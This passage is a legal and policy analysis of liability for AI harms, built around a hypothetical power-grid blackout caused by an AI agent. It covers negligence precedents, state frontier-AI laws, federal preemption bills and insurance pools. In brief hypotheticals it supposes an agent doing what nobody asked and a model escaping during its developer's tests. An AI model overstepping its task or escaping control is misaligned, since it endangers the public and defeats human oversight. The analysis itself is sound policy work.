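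The Supreme Court has also been narrowing secondary liability in other areas. In June 2026 it ruled for the technology company Cisco, which Falun Gong practitioners had accused of helping the Chinese government persecute them. The Court held that neither federal human rights statute in the case allows claims for aiding and abetting (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

All these cases concern federal law, but claims over a blackout would mostly arise under state negligence law, where judges can ignore Cox if they find it unpersuasive. No court appears to have applied Cox to a claim about physical injury.

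### Would a judge use them after the blackout?

The copyright and defamation rulings would probably have little effect on the blackout case. Negligence law already covers foreseeable physical injury, so a judge would not need to borrow rules from other areas of law.

But judges sometimes decide that a careless company owed the victim no duty, and they have done so after a real blackout. In July 1977 most of New York City lost power for about 25 hours. Julius Strauss, who was 77, fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building while going to the basement for water. In 1985 New York's highest court rejected his claim against the electricity company, Con Edison, although the company had been grossly negligent. Strauss's landlord had the contract for electricity in the building's shared areas, and the judges feared that the company might owe damages to millions of people if its duty extended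 beyond the contract. If a court applied similar reasoning to an AI developer that had no contract with any of the victims, all 60 families could lose their claims against it. Strauss's case may therefore be the most important precedent for the families' claims. Among the AI cases, the suits over the Florida State University shooting are more relevant than any of the copyright cases, because a ruling on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty would be a ruling about negligence.

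Volitional conduct is a copyright doctrine about who made a copy, so a tort judge would have no reason to apply it directly to a power cut. But Goranin describes volition as a form of proximate cause, which victims in a negligence case also have to prove. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about Perplexity's agent under the hacking statute when it called the agent a tool. A developer's lawyer could cite both lines of cases to argue that the contractor's instruction, not the developer's carelessness, was the real cause. That argument would not be very convincing if the instruction was harmless and the agent did something nobody had asked for, but it would be much more so if a customer had ordered the attack.

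Finally, a judge could say that a case with 60 deaths is different from one about song lyrics. Judges distinguish cases on much smaller differences, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left tort claims out of its ruling for Perplexity. But high stakes do not always help victims. In Taamneh, no justice relaxed the test for aiding and abetting, despite 39 deaths. In both Winterbottom and Strauss, the judges rejected an injured man's claim because they worried about how many others might follow. After September 11, by contrast, Judge Hellerstein held that the airlines did owe a duty to people on the ground, and Congress had already capped the airlines' total liability. A judge in the blackout case may find it easier to recognise a duty if someone else has already set a limit on liability.

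## Can legislatures and regulators replace a poor early rule in time?

A judge in the blackout case could ignore most of the early AI rulings, but would have to obey a valid statute. A statute can override a precedent, as Section 230 did with the ruling against Prodigy, or codify one. In 1998, Congress wrote part of the Netcom ruling, a decision by a single trial judge, into national law as the copyright safe harbour that later helped Quizlet. More often, a statute builds on what judges have already decided. If a statute makes developers liable for failing to take "reasonable care", courts will probably work out what that means from their earlier cases.

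A legislature that builds on precedent can leave a poor rule in place. Suppose Florida's courts hold that an AI developer owes no duty to people whom a user attacks, and the legislature then doubles the damages for any breach of a developer's duty. The victims of an attack would gain nothing, because under the precedent the developer would still owe them no duty.

The American Law Institute may influence both judges and legislators. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by the law professor Mark Geistfeld. The Institute's texts are not binding, but courts often adopt them. In 1965, two years after Traynor's opinion in Greenman's case, its second Restatement of Torts endorsed strict products liability, which helped the rule spread beyond California. Fewer courts followed its advice on aircraft. A text on AI could lead courts to reject a poor early ruling or to adopt it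 across the country, depending on which cases the drafters follow.

### Bills about chatbots and children

Legislators tend to respond to harms that people have already sued over. Ramakrishnan notes that the new liability statutes and bills mostly address the kinds of injury plaintiffs have alleged so far, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots.

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since January 2026, is a typical example. It covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like a social relationship. A company that runs one must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. K&L Gates expects plaintiffs to cite the statute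 even where it does not apply, as evidence of which dangers a company could foresee and which safeguards were reasonable.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, also grew out of concern for children. The senators presented it as a continuation of their work on protecting children online, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, and its findings mention teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them. But the bill would cover almost any AI system and injury. It would classify AI systems as products, let individuals sue in federal court, and make developers liable for carelessness and strictly liable for defects. It defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", which partly answers the objection that nobody designs a model's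 weights.

The bill would make a deployer liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, unless the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach. In that case, the deployer can be liable in the developer's place. A small clinic could therefore owe damages for a defect it had no means of finding if the company that rented it the model went bankrupt.

The AI LEAD Act would give families bereaved by the blackout a defect claim as well as a negligence claim, and it would prevent the contractor's disclaimer from unreasonably limiting the developer's liability. But the bill also counts financial injury as harm, so a waiter who lost nine days' wages might have a claim. If such claims covered $5 billion of the lost income, total valid claims would double to $10 billion, and each family's payment from the two companies would fall from $4.2 million to $2.1 million.

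The bill also has a gap that matters more for catastrophic harm than for harm from chatbots. To prove a defective design, a victim must normally show that a safer alternative existed "at the time of sale or distribution", but a model that escapes during its developer's own tests has been neither sold nor distributed. The victims could probably still sue under state negligence law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes.

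### Is this a second form of lock-in?

Early lawsuits could shape later law by setting legislators' agenda, even if no court followed them as precedents. One Illinois bill would treat familiar and unfamiliar harms very differently. According to Fortune (2026), Senate Bill 3261, which Anthropic supports, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. For catastrophic risks, it would require developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents.

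Legislators also copy each other. Another proposal in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, repeats one of the AI LEAD Act's findings almost word for word. The main federal bill on frontier models adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk with small changes.

SB 243 is incomplete, but that does not make it a bad rule that nobody can remove, because it does not prevent a court from holding a developer liable for a blackout. The danger is that a developer's lawyer could argue that the legislature knew how to give injured people a right to sue, gave one to chatbot users, and deliberately withheld it from victims of a catastrophe. That would be a good argument against reading a new right into a safety statute, but a poor one against an ordinary negligence claim, which does not need a statute.

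Legislative proposals are also broadening as the lawsuits do. Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating the shooting at Florida State University, wants legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Such a law would protect people who never used the chatbot, but legislators would have to decide what counts as playing a role in a crime and whether the company must have known about it.

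Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley used a Senate hearing in September to promote a forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Some legislators have proposed rules without waiting for a lawsuit. A Rhode Island bill that AI Frontiers described in 2025 would have made developers liable for injuries to non-users whenever the AI's behaviour would have been negligent or intentional in a human. It would also have presumed that the AI had whatever state of mind the claim required, unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill goes further than any court has, and it is not specifically about chatbots or children.

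### When a safety plan becomes evidence

Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million in the version AI Frontiers described in June 2025. Illinois' SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

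None of the three laws appears to let an injured member of the public sue for a violation. In California, only the attorney general can seek the fines, which reach $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the losses from a $20 billion blackout, so the laws may matter more for the evidence they create than for their fines.

Suppose the developer had promised in its framework that its agents would never operate power switches without a person's approval, then dropped this step to please a customer. A jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. The families might have a stronger case in California, where the evidence code presumes carelessness when a defendant violates a statute and thereby causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. Because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, breaking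 the promise would also violate the statute. No court seems to have applied the presumption to SB 53 yet, and the developer could still try to prove that it acted reasonably.

A developer that kept its promises would have useful evidence too, but not a complete defence. American courts have long held that an entire industry can be careless. In 1932 the Second Circuit held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have brought weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. A developer likewise could not avoid liability just by showing that its framework resembled other developers'. Similarly, under the AI LEAD Act, a product that broke a relevant safety law would automatically count as defective, but compliance would only be evidence for the court to weigh.

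This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "apply appropriate oversight to high-risk actions" is much harder to break than a promise about switches. A regulator can fix this by specifying what a framework must contain, which the federal bill would require within 180 days of becoming law.

### Shields for developers

Some proposals would protect developers from liability for the largest harms. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, covers events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect a developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). OpenAI publicly backed it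 in April (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*).

A merely careless developer would therefore be shielded from liability only if the accident was large enough. In the blackout, property damage would probably pass $1 billion, so the bereaved families would lose their claims against the developer and collect only the contractor's $200,000. If the same agent made the same mistake in one town, killing ten people and causing $50 million in property damage, the families could sue the developer. A developer might even owe less for a $1 billion accident than for a $900 million one. Price-Anderson also limits what nuclear companies owe, but it requires them to pay into a fund for victims, whereas SB 3444 required a published report.

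Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass and set a very low bar. Illinois enacted a different frontier AI law, SB 315, in July. Even so, SB 3444 is evidence that a poor rule on catastrophic harm could come from a legislature rather than an early lawsuit. A rule that a developer had lobbied for would also have a powerful defender from the start.

AI Frontiers describes a milder shield in California's SB 813, which proposed protecting developers who complied with independent safety standards. This would reward developers for doing something useful, but its value would depend on the quality of the standards. If the standard for power-grid agents had not covered switching lines off in a dangerous order, the developer could have complied with it and still caused the blackout.

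### Could Congress override the states?

Federal preemption, in which a valid federal law overrides state law, could remove an early rule in every state at once, whether the rule is poor or good.

Congress has tried several times to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*), but the Senate removed the ban. House Republican leaders reportedly considered another attempt that November, as the Center for American Progress notes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general preemption of state AI law.

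The Trump administration has also gone to court. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, a law mainly about discrimination by automated decisions. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement three days later, and state legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. A lawsuit can therefore undo a state statute before it has any effect.

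For victims, the most important question is whether preemption would cover tort law. The White House's March 2026 framework would cover it, because the framework asks Congress to preempt state laws on AI developer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). If Congress did so without creating a federal claim, bereaved families could not sue the developer, however careless it had been. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress does not usually preempt state law on new technologies without putting a federal rule in its place, so preemption with no federal replacement is less likely.

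Proposals in Congress have become narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, whose preemption clause would last three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the clause could override all three state frontier laws. The research institute LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

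Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent audits, and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The preemption section sets no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

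Negligence law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because the Act preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. The Act's use of the word "requirement" leaves some doubt, because the Supreme Court has sometimes read a ban on state "requirements" to include awards of damages. In 2008, for example, it held that a patient could not sue over a burst catheter that federal regulators had approved. Families in California could no longer rely on a breach of SB 53, but they could try to rely on a breach of the federal framework rules instead.

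But the bill would create one new immunity for catastrophes. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors to assess their safety measures, and nobody could sue those auditors after a disaster except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An auditor who carelessly approved the power-grid agent would owe the victims nothing. Cardozo reached a similar result for careless accountants in 1931, and most states later abandoned his rule. Congress would be adopting an even more protective rule before any audits have taken place.

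A separate Senate negotiation could matter more for liability. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that senators were discussing a law to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would impose a duty of care and override state AI laws. How much the bill would help victims depends on whether they could enforce the duty themselves. If only the government could enforce it, and the bill also overrode state negligence law, developers would no longer be liable to victims' families, even though the bill would appear to strengthen that liability.

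### Does liability discourage developers from looking for risks?

A company's own test results can help victims prove that it knew about a danger. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for AI, because society depends heavily on frontier developers to find out what their models can do. He concludes that liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" unless regulation accompanies it.

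A hypothetical example shows how the incentive works. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and a flawed model has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $5 million. A test costs $1 million and always finds the flaw, and a repair costs $30 million and works 80% of the time. The developer should test, because testing and repairing any flaw lowers the expected total cost to society to $3.5 million: $1 million for the test, $1.5 million for repairs and $1 million in remaining harm.

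But the developer cares about what it will pay. Suppose the victims have a 40% chance of proving carelessness if there was no test, and a 90% chance if test records show that the developer knew about the flaw. The table gives the developer's expected cost under that rule and two alternatives.

| Legal rule | Developer skips the test | Developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can use test records | $2 million | $3.4 million |
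| Victims cannot use test records | $2 million | $2.9 million |
| Victims can use test records, and skipping the test is itself strong evidence of carelessness (80% chance of winning) | $4 million | $3.4 million |

In this example, treating the failure to test as careless makes testing worthwhile, while keeping the records secret only reduces the penalty for testing. This is the best reply to the objection, because negligence law already covers dangers that a reasonable developer would have discovered. However, a court can blame a developer for skipping a test that others perform, but if nobody has invented the test, the court may not know that it was possible.

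Regulation can deal with that weakness better than liability can. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. Congress could also borrow a rule from aviation, where crash victims cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in a suit for damages. Companies therefore have less reason to fear the investigation. Victims can still use the underlying facts, which seems a sensible compromise for AI incidents too.

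In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who lacked evidence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court could have presumed that it had been careless. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that a company's proven carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new product liability rules contain comparable provisions, but only for defective products. A victim who accuses a hospital of carelessly using an AI system that isn't defective must still rely on each country's negligence law.

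### Insurance and a nuclear-style pool

A liability rule cannot produce money that the developer doesn't have, so some proposals would arrange the money in advance. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear power to propose that frontier developers be strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a limit, and be required to carry insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims would claim only from the developer. The developer's insurer would therefore pay even if a court decided that the contractor, the thief or nobody had caused the blackout.

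Sharing the cost would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. The American nuclear scheme raises about $16 billion by requiring contributions of roughly $165 million for each of about 95 reactors. Ramakrishnan names five companies that lead frontier AI development, and each would have to contribute $3.2 billion to raise the same amount. Google and Meta could afford that, but a younger company might go bankrupt when victims needed its contribution. One solution would be to collect the money before an accident, perhaps through an annual charge on computing power.

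A pool would give each developer a financial reason to watch its rivals. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up a joint body to inspect each other's plants, partly because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. But a group of five competitors could also use common safety rules to keep out a sixth, so a regulator would need to supervise them.

Exclusive liability also has a drawback, because if victims could claim only from the developer, a utility that ignored every warning about its AI agent would pay nothing. A statute could let the developer's insurer recover money from careless deployers afterwards. The utility would then still be held responsible, and victims would be kept out of the dispute over who was at fault.

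### Statutes, appeals and AI forecasts

Legislatures are not always slower than courts, as these examples show.

| Rule | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court's ruling for Cox | Suit filed, July 2018 | Decision, March 2026 | 7 years 8 months |
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Proposal, September 2022 | Applies from December 2026 | 4 years 2 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 1 year |
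| Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity | Suit filed, November 2025 | Decision, August 2026 | 9 months |
| Section 230 | Ruling against Prodigy, May 1995 | Enacted, February 1996 | Under 9 months |

The ruling on Perplexity came quickly because a company can appeal against an order to stop doing something without waiting for a final judgment.

AI may advance faster than most of these processes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A suit filed today would end in August 2034 if it took as long as the one against Cox. A bill that moved as fast as SB 53 would take effect at the end of 2027.

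These forecasts are about AI's abilities, not disasters, and they may be wrong. Ramakrishnan accepts that progress could falter but thinks the history of AI suggests it would soon resume. Slower progress would give courts and legislatures more time to correct mistakes, but the extra time would not help if they waited for a catastrophe before starting.

Congress is unlikely to act this year. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, introduced in July, as still in committee. Both it and the AI LEAD Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), for NPR, reports that legislators have become more willing to regulate AI but that the process may not be quick.

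The November elections improved the prospects for liability bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). But President Trump, whose framework would shield developers from lawsuits, can veto bills until January 2029. If all members vote, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Lau and colleagues suggest that the states may move faster. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

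Congress could also pass a liability law after a catastrophe. The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm came earlier, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The firm warns that this may be unfair and raise constitutional problems. A retroactive law could still help victims win compensation, but one passed after the blackout could not have persuaded the developer to test its agent longer.

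Regulators could act before the harm if Congress gave them the power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could follow it with renewable 90-day orders after a formal finding. A suspension would be far faster than any lawsuit or statute, but it would depend on somebody recognising the danger in time. In the blackout, the agent was carrying out an ordinary maintenance task, and the Secretary might have had no reason to intervene until the lines were off.
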